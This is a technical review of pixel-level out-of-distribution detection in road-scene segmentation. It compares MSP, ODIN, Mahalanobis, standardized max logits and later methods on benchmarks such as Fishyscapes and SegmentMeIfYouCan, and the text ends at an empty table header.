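Two image datasets can share many classes, so a researcher cannot label every pixel of the second dataset OOD. Blum and colleagues had avoided this problem by pasting objects into Cityscapes scenes. Angus and colleagues objected that the objects' wrong sizes and hard edges made these images unrealistic, so they adapted two sets of real photographs instead.

The first was SUN, a collection of 908 kinds of scene, including streets, forests and conference rooms, with 3,819 kinds of label. Angus and colleagues counted labels that match a Cityscapes class, such as "person", as ID, and labels such as "roof" or "chair" as OOD. They excluded ambiguous labels from the evaluation, such as "path", which can mean a pavement or a dirt track in the woods. They used a quarter of the images only to tune ODIN.

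The second was the India Driving Dataset, which has all the Cityscapes classes plus the auto-rickshaw. But familiar classes also look different on Indian roads, and Angus and colleagues show that this alone raised the entropy scores, most of all for bicycles, people and pavements. They therefore kept only cars as the familiar class and auto-rickshaws as the unknown one. This is a near-OOD test because rickshaws resemble cars and share the same streets.

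They also used images of Gaussian noise, which varies independently from pixel to pixel, and Perlin noise, which forms smooth blobs of colour. Every pixel in these images is OOD.

Angus and colleagues mixed every OOD set with Cityscapes images. As a result, many familiar pixels in the SUN test come from the same source as the training data, while all the unfamiliar ones come from elsewhere. A score that responds to the style of a photograph would do well on such a test. Resizing may add to the difference, because the group enlarged the SUN images to 1024 by 2048 pixels, and the smallest originally had only about a fifth as many.

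Besides AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve and FPR95, they introduced MaxIoU. It is the highest value of

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

over all thresholds, where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of OOD pixels found, ID pixels flagged and OOD pixels missed. The correctly accepted ID pixels, usually the great majority, do not appear in the formula, so they cannot hide false alarms. Since IoU = F1/(2 − F1), where F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, the threshold with the highest IoU is also the one with the highest F1. Chan and colleagues later used the best F1 to set the default threshold in their benchmark.

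Because the test sets contain so many pixels, Angus and colleagues approximated all the metrics with 400 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1. This could have lowered ODIN's measured performance at high temperatures. With 19 classes and T = 1000, a pixel with equal logits scores 0.0526 and one whose top logit exceeds all the others by 20 scores 0.0536, so thresholds 0.0025 apart may not separate them. Unless they rescaled these scores first, tuning would have favoured a much lower temperature than the one that worked best on most whole-image tests.

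### Which detectors did best

Angus and colleagues present the detection results as bar charts without numerical values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

With PSPNet on SUN, the three post-hoc detectors ranked as they had on images, with the Mahalanobis distance first, ODIN second and the MSP last. With the same network on Indian roads, ODIN ranked first, the MSP second and the Mahalanobis distance last. The confidence branch, which had beaten the MSP on images, did worse than the MSP.

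With DeepLabV3+, mutual information was the best score on Indian roads by three of the four metrics, followed by ODIN. Mutual information had been among the worst on PSPNet. The confidence branch also improved greatly, especially on noise, which Angus and colleagues call peculiar. The ranking of the scores on DeepLabV3+ also varied with the metric, so they consider its results less conclusive.

Their conclusion changed between Angus's master's thesis, *Towards Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019), and the paper, published about three months later. The thesis used one new dataset and concluded that the image-level ranking did transfer to pixels, whereas the paper used two and concluded that it did not. If the thesis relied on SUN, both conclusions fit the results.

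Chan and colleagues later found both orders on other data. On their web photographs of road anomalies, average precision was 33.1% for ODIN, 28.0% for the MSP and 20.0% for the Mahalanobis distance, the same order as on Indian roads. On LostAndFound, a set of small hazards on German roads, it was 55.0% for the Mahalanobis distance, 51.0% for ODIN and 30.1% for the MSP, the same order as on SUN. They explain that detectors built on Cityscapes statistics do worse when the surroundings change. LostAndFound used the same camera setup as Cityscapes, which fits this account. In the SUN test, the change of surroundings may even have helped, because it mostly affected the pixels the detector was supposed to flag.

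Henriksson and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, although they tested for wrong labels on known classes instead of unknown objects. They avoided the memory problem by computing a Mahalanobis distance from the 19 class outputs of each pixel, which let them run it on DeepLabV3+ as well as PSPNet. Because these outputs are softmax probabilities, this version loses the information about overall feature strength that the original distance uses. The AUROC was 88% to 89% for all three of their networks on Cityscapes validation images, but fell to between 61% and 73% on images of American roads from BDD100K, another driving dataset.

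They also set an example safety requirement that a network keep predictions for at least half the pixels with a risk, defined as 1 − IoU, of at most 15%. No network met it on BDD100K, where the lowest risk at half coverage was 28.6%. On several datasets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk because it removed correct predictions instead of wrong ones.

With PSPNet, VarSum was the worst detector on the real photographs but one of the best on Gaussian noise. Someone choosing a detector by its results on that noise could therefore have picked the one least suited to street scenes.

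Angus and colleagues also report that every method scored much lower on pixels than the values of about 0.95 or more that the original papers gave for images. Part of this gap probably comes from those papers' easier tests, since the MSP also scored well below 0.95 on OpenOOD's near-OOD images. The Waterloo study did not run the same detectors on whole images under matching conditions, so it cannot separate the effect of moving to pixels from the effect of harder data.

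Both networks are also old, from 2016 and 2018. Detector rankings at the image level changed between ResNets and Transformers, so the ranking found here may not hold for newer segmentation networks.

### False alarms at edges, shadows and distances

In all the example maps Angus and colleagues show, the borders between classes stand out as unfamiliar. An ordinary street scene has many such borders, such as where a car meets the road or a tree meets the sky.

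The labels are part of the cause. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that people who label images pixel by pixel make most of their mistakes near boundaries. When similar pixels are labeled sometimes as road and sometimes as pavement, a network trained on them learns to divide the probability between the two classes. More data would not remove this uncertainty, which is called aleatoric. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that it rises at object boundaries and for objects far from the camera.

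The networks' design is another cause. Both compute logits on a coarse grid and upsample them by interpolation just before the softmax. Suppose neighbouring grid points have logits of (10, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0) for road, car and person. Each point has an MSP above 0.999. Halfway between them, interpolation gives (5, 5, 0) and an MSP of 0.498. This low score reflects only the change from one known class to another. The maximum logit also drops, from 10 to 5, so replacing the softmax probability with a raw logit would not solve the problem.

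Class borders also explain the weakness of the confidence branch. In segmentation, many of the errors that lower c lie along these borders, and Angus and colleagues found that the branch had mostly learned to highlight them. On noise images, PSPNet assigned one class to most of the picture, so the branch had few borders to mark and gave many OOD pixels high confidence.

The Waterloo researchers tried to remove the high scores along object borders with erosion, dilation and other classical filters. On an anomaly map, erosion replaces each score with the lowest one nearby, which erases thin bright lines, and dilation then restores the size of the larger bright areas. Detection improved by only about 0.001, possibly because such filters can also erase small or thin anomalies and do little about broad false alarms. Standardized Max Logits, a later method, corrects boundary pixels using the scores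 around them.

Many of the broad false alarms came from shadows and distant objects. In a Cityscapes example, pixels at the far end of the road and on the side of the street shaded by a building had high anomaly scores. Angus and colleagues suggest that such features hardly affect the score of a whole image but disrupt individual pixels, which would help explain why pixel-level detection is harder.

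### Unknown objects with confident labels

The missed objects have a different cause. In one Indian street scene, both networks labelled an auto-rickshaw "car" with about the same entropy as the real cars nearby, so no entropy threshold could have flagged the rickshaw and accepted the cars.

Mutual information worked better on another rickshaw. Both networks gave different labels to different parts of it, and most of its pixels scored higher than the cars. DeepLabV3+ separated the two better than PSPNet, mainly because it gave the cars lower scores, while the rickshaw's scores stayed about the same. A detector can therefore improve because its network handles familiar objects better, even if the scores for an unfamiliar object barely change.

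The network failed more dangerously on a SUN photograph of a flooded road, where it labelled the water "road" and gave it a low anomaly score. A vehicle could therefore drive into deep water. The risk is much the same if the image counts as a covariate shift, on the grounds that a flooded road is still a road and differs only in appearance.

Angus and colleagues conclude more generally that the detectors also fail when a network is confident in a wrong label. For the MSP, ODIN and entropy, this follows almost directly from the formulas, since all three use the same logits as the label. A distance in feature space could in principle avoid the problem, but it did worse than the MSP on the Indian roads. Angus and colleagues do not explain why the flooded road was scored as in-distribution and ordinary shadows as out-of-distribution.

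### Small objects and the base rate

Rare anomalies lower a detector's precision, and the effect is large for a single small object. An image of 2048 by 1024 pixels has 2,097,152 pixels. An object of 50 by 50 pixels covers 2,500 of them, or 0.12%. Suppose a detector finds 95% of the object's pixels and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

- correctly flagged: 0.95 × 2,500 = 2,375
- wrongly flagged: 0.05 × 2,094,652 ≈ 104,733
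- precision: 2,375 / (2,375 + 104,733) ≈ 2.2%

About 98 of every 100 flagged pixels show something familiar. If the scores of both groups are Gaussian with equal variance, this detector has an AUROC of 99%.

Class borders alone could account for the false alarms. A band ten pixels wide and 10,500 pixels long, about five times the width of the image, contains about 105,000 pixels. The outlines of the cars, poles, people and buildings in a busy street can easily add up to that length.

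The problem is hard to see in the Waterloo test sets because OOD pixels are common in them. For every OOD pixel, there are about 3 ID pixels in SUN and 7.5 in the Indian roads set. The table applies the same error rates to both.

| Test | Share of OOD pixels | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SUN with Cityscapes | 25% | 86% |
| Indian roads with Cityscapes | 12% | 72% |
| One 50 × 50 object in a street | 0.12% | 2.2% |

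A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more of the object. Under the same Gaussian assumption, a threshold that detects half the object's pixels wrongly flags about 0.05% of the others. This gives roughly 1,050 false pixels and 1,250 correct ones, so precision rises to 54%. Detecting half of an object may be enough for a vehicle to brake for it, provided the correct pixels lie close together and the false ones are scattered. But false alarms along borders and in shadows cluster, so they can look like objects.

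The example is close to real conditions. In Chan and colleagues' set of road obstacles, 0.12% of all pixels belong to obstacles and 39% to the road, and the evaluation covers only these two groups. When each method's threshold is set to find 95% of the obstacle pixels, the MSP wrongly flags 16.6% of the road pixels, ODIN 15.4% and the Mahalanobis distance 13.1%. These rates imply a precision of about 2% for all three.

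In the 50 by 50 example, with 95% of the object found, at least half the flagged pixels are correct only if the false-alarm rate is no higher than about 0.11%. Specialised systems now report rates this low on some tests. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 0.06% on the Lost & Found part of Fishyscapes, compared with 2.52% for an earlier method. A rate of 0.06% would give a precision of about 65% in the example.

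## Standardized Max Logits: correcting pixel scores by class and by neighbourhood

The Waterloo study did not include the maximum logit, which improves on the MSP for whole images when a classifier has many similar classes. Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets of road scenes to test it on individual pixels.

### The maximum logit on StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly

StreetHazards comes from a driving simulator. Hendrycks and colleagues placed three-dimensional models in the simulated streets before rendering the scene, to avoid the hard edges and wrong lighting of pasted objects. Three simulated towns supply 5,125 training images with 12 classes. Two other towns supply 1,500 test images containing 250 different unknown objects, including kangaroos, bathtubs and pirate ships. The objects' sizes and positions are sometimes unrealistic. Some of the object choices are debatable, since fire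 trucks and trailers count as anomalies although "vehicle" is a training class.

BDD-Anomaly uses real photographs from BDD100K. Hendrycks and colleagues treated motorcycles, bicycles and trains as unknown and removed every image containing one from the training and validation data. This left 6,280 training images and gave 810 test images. BDD100K has 10,229 labelled bicycles and 4,296 motorcycles but only 180 trains, so the test mostly measures how well a detector finds bicycles and motorcycles.

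They trained a PSPNet on each dataset and compared six scores. In this section, FPR95 is the share of familiar pixels flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels.

| Score | StreetHazards, AP | AUROC | FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly, AP | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.6% | 87.7% | 33.7% | 3.7% | 87.7% | 24.5% |
| Maximum logit | 10.6% | 89.3% | 26.5% | 5.4% | 92.6% | 14.0% |
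| Confidence branch | 1.5% | 65.7% | 68.4% | 3.9% | 85.6% | 25.6% |
| Variance under dropout | 7.5% | 69.9% | 79.4% | 4.3% | 90.8% | 16.6% |
| Probability of "background" | 4.5% | 58.6% | 69.0% | 1.1% | 69.7% | 40.1% |
| Reconstruction error | 2.2% | 66.1% | 91.7% | 0.7% | 64.0% | 74.1% |

The maximum logit scores best on every measure, but its average precision is low. Anomalies cover 0.83% of a BDD-Anomaly image on average, so an AP of 5.4% is about six and a half times what random scores would get. In a typical image of 1280 by 720 pixels, an FPR95 of 14% means wrongly flagging about 128,000 pixels while correctly flagging about 7,300.

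These AP values were also computed per image and then averaged, because the scores of all the pixels did not fit in memory. This procedure does not penalize a detector whose scores drift from one scene to the next, although a vehicle has to use one threshold for all scenes. The values are therefore not strictly comparable with an AP computed over all pixels at once.

Both the MSP and the maximum logit gave false alarms along class borders, as in the Waterloo study, but the maximum logit gave fewer. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that one class's logit may rise across the border as the other's falls. Suppose the logits for road and car are (10, 8) on one side of a border and (8, 10) on the other. Halfway between, they are (9, 9), so the MSP falls from 0.88 to 0.50 while the maximum logit only falls from 10 to 9. This explanation works only if both logits are high near the border, unlike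 in the earlier interpolation example, where the maximum logit fell by half.

### One scale for all classes

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, identified another weakness of the maximum logit, which is that its typical range differs between predicted classes. A pixel of an unknown object that the network labels "road" can therefore have a higher maximum logit than an ordinary pixel of a train. This can happen because the training loss constrains only the differences between a pixel's logits.

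Their method, SML, first records the usual range for each class. Let L(u) be the maximum logit at pixel u and ŷ(u) the class the network predicts there. Over all N_c training pixels with the predicted class c,

μ_c = (1/N_c) · sum of L(u)

σ_c² = (1/N_c) · sum of (L(u) − μ_c)².

The standardized score of a test pixel is then

S(u) = (L(u) − μ_ŷ(u)) / σ_ŷ(u),

and −S(u) serves as the anomaly score. The statistics depend on predicted classes, so they require training images but no labels, and amount to two numbers per class.

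As a made-up example, suppose pixels labelled "road" have a mean maximum logit of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, and pixels labelled "fence" have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Pixel | Predicted class | Maximum logit | Standardized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | Road | 8 | (8 − 12)/2 = −2 |
| Ordinary fence | Fence | 6 | (6 − 6)/1.5 = 0 |

The fence looks more suspicious than the unknown object on raw logits, but less suspicious on standardized scores. If the logits within each class are Gaussian, a raw threshold of 8 would detect the object but also flag about 91% of all fence pixels, and a threshold low enough to accept most fence pixels would miss the object. A threshold of −2 on the standardized scores detects the object and flags about 2% of the pixels in either class.

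Standardizing never changes the order of two pixels with the same predicted class, because it subtracts the same mean from both scores and divides by the same standard deviation. It helps only when comparing pixels with different predicted classes. If a network labels an auto-rickshaw "car" and gives it the same maximum logit as the real cars, SML cannot separate them.

### Borders and stray pixels

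The next step deals with false alarms at class borders. A pixel counts as a boundary pixel if the predicted class changes within a distance r of it, where the distance is the number of horizontal plus vertical steps. The mask M(v) is 0 for boundary pixels and 1 for all others. Jung and colleagues replace the score of a boundary pixel with the average over the non-boundary pixels in the 3 by 3 window around it:

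new S(u) = (sum of S(v) · M(v)) / (sum of M(v)), for v in the window.

The method applies the step four times, starting with r = 8 and reducing r by 2 each time, so that scores from outside the border region spread towards the border. If a boundary pixel has a score of −3 and the non-boundary pixels in its window have scores of −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, its new score is their average, −0.1. If those neighbours belong to an unknown object and score −2, the boundary pixel also gets −2, so the step can also extend an anomaly's scores to its edge.

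Some stray pixels away from borders also differ sharply from their surroundings. The last step smooths the whole map with a 7 by 7 grid of Gaussian weights,

K(i, j) = (1/(2πσ²)) · exp(−(i² + j²)/(2σ²)), with i and j from −3 to 3 and σ = 1.

The grid points are six pixels apart (a dilation of 6), so the filter covers an area 37 pixels wide but uses only 49 scores.

### What each step contributed

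Jung and colleagues used a DeepLabV3+ trained on Cityscapes. They tested it on the two Fishyscapes validation sets, one with real obstacles (Lost & Found) and one with pasted objects (Static), and on Road Anomaly, which has 60 photographs from the web. Each cell gives AP and, after the slash, FPR95.

| Score | Lost & Found | Static | Road Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 6.0% / 45.6% | 14.2% / 34.1% | 20.6% / 68.4% |
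| Maximum logit | 18.8% / 38.1% | 28.0% / 28.5% | 24.4% / 64.9% |
| SML, all steps | 36.6% / 14.5% | 48.7% / 16.8% | 25.8% / 49.7% |

On the hidden Lost & Found test images, SML reached an AP of 31.1%, compared with 1.8% for the MSP. This was the best result at the time among methods that did not retrain the segmentation network, train a second network, or use OOD data. SML also improved AP with three smaller networks on the validation images, but only to between 14% and 19%.

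The next table shows results on the Lost & Found validation images as the steps are added one at a time. The running times are for a 2048 by 1024 pixel image on one graphics card, and include the time taken by the segmentation network.

| Score | AP | FPR95 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 18.8% | 38.1% | 60.5 ms (network alone) |
| Standardized | 27.6% | 15.5% | 61.4 ms |
| … with boundary suppression | 31.6% | 14.6% | 74.7 ms |
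| … with smoothing | 36.0% | 15.7% | – |
| … with both | 36.6% | 14.5% | 75.0 ms |

Standardizing accounts for nearly all of the drop in FPR95 and about half of the gain in AP, and takes less than a millisecond. Of the two neighbourhood steps, smoothing raises AP more. Without boundary suppression, smoothing also raises FPR95 slightly, probably because it spreads the high anomaly scores at borders to the pixels beside them.

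The full method increases running time by 24%, nearly all of it for boundary suppression. Jung and colleagues call the additional computation negligible, which is true only of the number of arithmetic operations. Once the map has been smoothed, boundary suppression raises AP by only half a point and lowers FPR95 by about one point, so a system short of time could reasonably leave it out. Even the full method takes about half as long as SynthCP (147 ms), which uses an extra network to reconstruct the image from the predicted labels and then looks for differences.

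Neither neighbourhood step is much use without standardization. Applying both to the raw maximum logit lowered AP by 1.5 points and raised FPR95 by 2.6 points. In the invented example, averaging an ordinary road pixel at 12 with an ordinary fence pixel at 6 gives 9, which is unusually low for road and unusually high for fence. After standardization, both pixels score 0, so their average is also 0.

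To measure the practical effect of false alarms, Jung and colleagues applied the thresholds that catch 95% of the Lost & Found obstacles to ordinary Cityscapes images, where every flagged pixel loses its class label. The segmentation accuracy (mIoU) fell from 80.3% to 19.2% with the MSP, 26.2% with the maximum logit and 68.7% with SML. SML's loss of nearly twelve points is still large for a system that runs all the time, but the other two scores leave hardly any usable segmentation.

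### What standardization cannot mend

The network always assigns an unknown object to a wrong class, so SML compares the object with that class's statistics. This helps detection if the class normally has high logits. In the example, the object with a maximum logit of 8 scores −2 because the network labels it "road". If the network had labelled it "fence", the same logit would have given +1.33, and the object would have looked more familiar than the average fence.

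Mistakes on familiar objects have the opposite effect. A fence pixel that the network labels "road" with a maximum logit of 7 scores −2.5, so it looks more anomalous than the unknown object. This is a false alarm for an OOD detector, even though the label is wrong. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021) similarly criticises the MSP, the maximum logit and SML for being unable to distinguish a difficult familiar pixel from an anomaly. One mean and one deviation per class are not enough to tell whether a logit is low because a fence is far away and in shadow or because the object is not a fence.

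The means and deviations also depend on the training scenes. If snow or gravel in a new place lowers the road logits from 12 to 9, ordinary road gets a score of −1.5, close to an object's −2. Consistent with this concern, SML doubled the maximum logit's AP on Lost & Found, which was recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, but raised it by only 1.4 points on the more varied Road Anomaly photographs.

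The choice of network and training data can matter more than standardizing. In *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Galesso, Bravo and colleagues report an AP of 37.9% on Road Anomaly for the plain maximum logit, compared with 25.8% for SML. They trained their network on BDD100K, which covers diverse driving conditions, but its architecture also differs from that of Jung and colleagues' network, so the training data may not explain all of the gap.

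Later papers also report conflicting results for SML on Lost & Found. *OoDDINO* lists an AP of 22.7% and an FPR95 of 33.5%, much worse than Jung and colleagues' validation results. It lists an AP of 40.3% for the MSP, whereas Jung and colleagues measured 6.0%. These differences suggest that the scores did not all come from the same network. A ranking from such a table is therefore weak evidence of the effect of standardization, which is best judged by comparing scores on one network, as in the ablation.

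Smoothing can erase small objects, as Jung and colleagues acknowledge. The central weight of the filter is 1/(2π), or about 0.16, and the nearest other grid points lie six pixels away. If an unknown object is at most six pixels wide and high, all the other grid points fall outside it. Such an object with a score of −3, on a road that scores 0, would score about −0.5 after smoothing, well within the normal range. An object of 50 by 50 pixels would keep its score of −3 at the centre. Distant obstacles, which a fast vehicle needs to notice early, are the most likely to be erased because they look small in the image.

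### Scores that look inside the network

Later researchers have tried to detect anomalies with an already trained segmentation network without changing its predictions. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a training-free method and argues that this approach is practical because a developer can add such a detector to an existing system.

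Zöngür (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Post-hoc Decoupling Semantic Segmentation*, removes a source of variation that SML leaves in place, the length of each pixel's feature vector. Apart from the offset, a logit is the product of this length, the length of the class's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. According to this master's thesis, the length of the feature vector mainly reflects outside conditions rather than what the object is. In the invented example, if poor light halved the length for a road pixel, its road logit would drop from 12 to 6 and its standardized score from 0 to −3. Zöngür scales every feature vector to the same length before computing the logits, and reports consistent improvements across several datasets and networks. Scaling the class weights as well, which helps in image classification, did not help in segmentation.

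MOoSe, the method of Galesso and colleagues, adds small trained output heads to a fixed network and combines their predictions with the original one. DeepLabV3 processes the surroundings of a pixel at several scales in parallel before merging the results, and MOoSe gives each scale its own head. In one StreetHazards scene, five separately trained networks gave mostly the same labels to a large unknown object, but the heads' predictions differed, which made the object detectable. For the maximum logit, MOoSe raised AP on StreetHazards from 13.6% to 15.2% and lowered FPR95 from 23.3% to 17.6%. An ensemble of complete networks reached an AP of 14.6% and an FPR95 of 21.8%. MOoSe is not strictly post-hoc because the heads require training.

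A larger gain came from comparing pixels with stored training features. Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, keep 100,000 feature vectors from the training images and score each location by its mean distance to the three nearest of them:

s(u) = (d₁(u) + d₂(u) + d₃(u)) / 3.

They call this score DNP. Their combined version, cDNP, rescales the distance and the energy score to comparable ranges and adds them. Like the nearest-neighbour score for whole images, the method does not depend on one mean and standard deviation per class. The table gives AP.

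| Network | Test | Energy | DNP | cDNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Road Anomaly | 28.6% | 27.8% | 33.6% |
| ResNet-50 | StreetHazards | 23.9% | 15.3% | 25.1% |
| Vision Transformer | Road Anomaly | 56.4% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Vision Transformer | StreetHazards | 18.2% | 45.7% | 43.9% |

With the ResNet, the distance alone was worse than the energy score on both datasets. With the Transformer, it more than doubled the AP on StreetHazards. The researchers attribute part of this to the Transformer's attention heads, which divide the features into groups. Varying the number of groups changed the results in both kinds of network. The method does relatively poorly on very small objects because the Transformer's feature map is coarse. SML's smoothing has the same weakness for a different reason.

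### Neighbours by similarity

SML smooths scores over pixels that are close together in the image, but pixels can also be related because the network represents them similarly. In *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models*, Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) divide the features of a street image into five clusters and flag a whole cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a maximum logit below 1.5. A few confident pixels in the middle of an unknown object then no longer escape detection, but a cluster can mix familiar and unfamiliar pixels. With a large recent network, the method reached an AP of 50.0% on Road Anomaly, but its FPR95 was 61.6%, worse than SML's 49.7%. Nayal and colleagues chose the 30% limit as the best compromise between recall and false alarms, and that choice requires examples of anomalies even though the method needs no training.

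Zeng and Tomite (2024), in *Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes*, avoid such hard divisions. They update each pixel's embedding, the feature vector from which the network computes its logits, using the embeddings of similar pixels:

1. Compute the cosine similarity W(u, v) between the embeddings of every pair of pixels.
2. Turn the similarities into weights, P(u, v) = exp(W(u, v)/τ) / (sum over v′ ≠ u of exp(W(u, v′)/τ)), with τ = 0.01 and P(u, u) = 0.
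3. Starting from the original embeddings m₀, repeat mₜ₊₁ = α · P · mₜ + (1 − α) · m₀ for a fixed number of steps.
4. Compute the logits and the anomaly score from the final embeddings.

The weights from each pixel add up to one, so they can serve as the probabilities of a random walk that moves between similar pixels and returns to its start with probability 1 − α. If the network's last layer is linear, averaging the embeddings also averages the logits. Suppose an oddly lit patch of road has a road logit of 5, and its closest matches have logits of 9 and 10 with equal weight. One step with α = 0.99 raises the patch's logit to 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 5 ≈ 9.5. An animal standing on that road keeps a low logit as long as its pixels resemble each other more than they resemble the road. Unlike SML's smoothing, the average can use similar pixels far away in the image.

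The small τ is essential. At τ = 0.01, a pixel with a similarity of 0.9 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one with 0.8, so the many dissimilar pixels hardly count. At τ = 0.1 the ratio is only 2.7, and the AP on Road Anomaly fell from 87.3% to 31.5%.

Zeng and Tomite added the walk to four existing detectors. The results below, written as AP/FPR95, are for two of them, PEBAL and RbA.

| Detector | Test | Original | With random walk |
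|---|---|---|---|
| PEBAL | Lost & Found | 58.8% / 4.8% | 66.9% / 3.7% |
| PEBAL | Road Anomaly | 45.1% / 44.6% | 50.3% / 36.8% |
| RbA | Lost & Found | 70.8% / 6.3% | 71.2% / 6.1% |
| RbA | Road Anomaly | 85.4% / 6.9% | 87.3% / 5.3% |

All four detectors had already learned from outlier images, so the experiments do not show how much the walk would help a network trained only on familiar scenes. The paper's main text gives α = 0.99 for every dataset, but its supplement lists values from 0.1 to 0.99 depending on the detector and the test, so some of the improvement may come from tuning α. Zeng and Tomite note that the walk helps less when the network's own predictions are badly wrong, and that familiar pixels at the edge of an unknown object can be very close to the object's pixels in the embedding space.

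Comparing all pairs of pixels also takes a lot of computation. An embedding map of 512 by 1024 pixels has 524,288 locations and about 275 billion pairs. Zeng and Tomite therefore divide the map into 4 or 16 parts, depending on the network, and stop after 5 or 20 steps. With 4 parts and 20 steps, RbA still slowed from 11.1 to 2.0 images per second. Dividing the map into 64 parts raised the speed to 6.3 images per second and lowered AP by about two thirds of a percentage point, to 86.7%.

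## Road-scene benchmarks and the systems that overtook plain pixel scores

Jung and colleagues, like Zeng and Tomite, measured most of their gains on images with public labels, which researchers can consult while choosing settings. Two road-scene benchmarks, Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan, hide their test labels. On SegmentMeIfYouCan's road obstacles, the share of road pixels wrongly flagged at 95% recall fell from 16.6% for the MSP to 0.02% for a recent system. But most of the newer systems also changed the network, the training data or both, so a better scoring rule explains only part of the improvement.

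### Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues kept the Fishyscapes test images hidden and released only small validation sets. If both the familiar images and the anomalies are public, a classifier may get good results just by learning to tell those two sets apart. Participants submit a program, and the organisers run it on the hidden images.

To make Fishyscapes Static, one of the benchmark's three parts, Blum and colleagues cut objects such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes out of PASCAL VOC photographs and pasted them into Cityscapes street scenes at random sizes and positions. They added artificial fog to some of the backgrounds so that a program could not find the objects by comparing each image with the public original.

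Fishyscapes Web uses objects newly collected from the internet. Blum and colleagues planned to replace them every three months to keep testing submitted programs on new objects. According to Zhao and colleagues, the last update was in August 2022.

Fishyscapes Lost & Found contains 375 real photographs from the LostAndFound dataset, 100 for validation and 275 for testing. The original labels covered only the hazards and, coarsely, the road, so Blum and colleagues labelled the rest of each image. They left out scenes where the hazard was a child or a bicycle, because Cityscapes contains both.

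The Web results show why real photographs were needed. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues blended the pasted objects in more carefully, using colour matching, motion blur and other effects. Their own best score, which estimates the density of the network's features, fell from an AP of 78.9% to 41.9%, while the MSP stayed at about 18%. The density score had probably responded partly to traces of the pasting. On the real Lost & Found test images it reached only 4.3%, against 1.8% for the MSP and 0.3% for random scores.

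### The anomaly and obstacle tracks

SegmentMeIfYouCan uses only real photographs. Chan and colleagues divided it into two tracks because "unknown object" and "object in the way" are different targets.

The anomaly track has 100 web photographs from around the world. They show 26 kinds of object that do not occur in Cityscapes, mostly animals and unusual vehicles, and the objects can appear anywhere in the picture. Chan and colleagues excluded ambiguous regions and background content such as mountains from the evaluation.

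The obstacle track has 327 photographs taken in Switzerland and Germany, with 31 kinds of object placed on the road, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The task is to find anything on the road that a car cannot drive over, whether or not its class is known, but Chan and colleagues chose objects that also count as anomalies, so detectors of unknown classes can also be used. The scores cover only pixels on the road and its obstacles.

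Anyone can download the images, but researchers must upload their predictions to have them scored. At least three people checked each labelled image.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

Anomalies in the first track range from 122 to 883,319 pixels. A pixel-level score depends mostly on the largest ones, so Chan and colleagues added a measure that gives every connected anomalous region the same weight.

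Let k be a true region, P all predicted regions that touch it, and A the pixels of all other true regions. The adjusted intersection over union is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|,

where the backslash means "without". Suppose two obstacles of 100 pixels each stand close together, and one predicted region covers both of them plus 20 pixels of road between them. The ordinary IoU for either obstacle is 100/220 = 0.45. The adjusted version leaves the other obstacle out of the denominator and gives 100/120 = 0.83. A car needs to know where the obstacles are, but it matters little whether the detector separates them.

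A true region counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a limit τ, and as missed (FN) otherwise. A predicted region is a false alarm (FP) if the share of its pixels that lie on true anomalies is at most τ. These counts give

F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP),

which the benchmark averages over eleven limits from 0.25 to 0.75. For the earlier example of a detector that finds an obstacle of 99,000 pixels but misses one of 1,000, the object-level F1 is only 2/(2 + 1) = 67%.

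The result also depends on how the anomaly map becomes regions. By default, the benchmark deletes predicted regions smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly track and smaller than 50 in the obstacle track. Without this step, the MSP's false alarms in the obstacle track rose from 1,503 to 9,624 at τ = 0.5, and its mean F1 fell from 6.9% to 1.4%.

### How the image-level detectors scored

Chan and colleagues ran the MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance on the same type of network, a DeepLabV3+. They compared these three methods with maximized entropy, a method by Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2021) that fine-tunes this network on outlier images. They did not test the maximum logit. Fishyscapes here means the Lost & Found validation images.

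| Score | Fishyscapes, AP / FPR95 | Anomaly track, AP | Mean F1 | Obstacle track, AP | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 5.6% / 40.5% | 28.0% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| ODIN | 15.5% / 38.4% | 33.1% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 10.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 32.9% / 8.7% | 20.0% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 5.5% |
| Maximized entropy | 44.3% / 37.7% | 85.5% | 34.5% | 85.1% | 54.2% |

The object-level results are especially poor. At τ = 0.5, the MSP found 62 of the 388 obstacles and raised about 24 false alarms for each one it found. ODIN took 17 seconds per image and the Mahalanobis distance took 64, compared with about one second for the MSP.

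On the Fishyscapes images, which come from the same camera setup as Cityscapes, the older Mahalanobis distance still had a much lower FPR95 than maximized entropy.

Unfamiliar road surfaces caused many of the failures in the obstacle track. The table gives AP for some of these surfaces. The night and snowstorm images belong to an extra set of 85 photographs, which Chan and colleagues left out of the main results because they differ so much from the training data.

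| Scene | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Maximized entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
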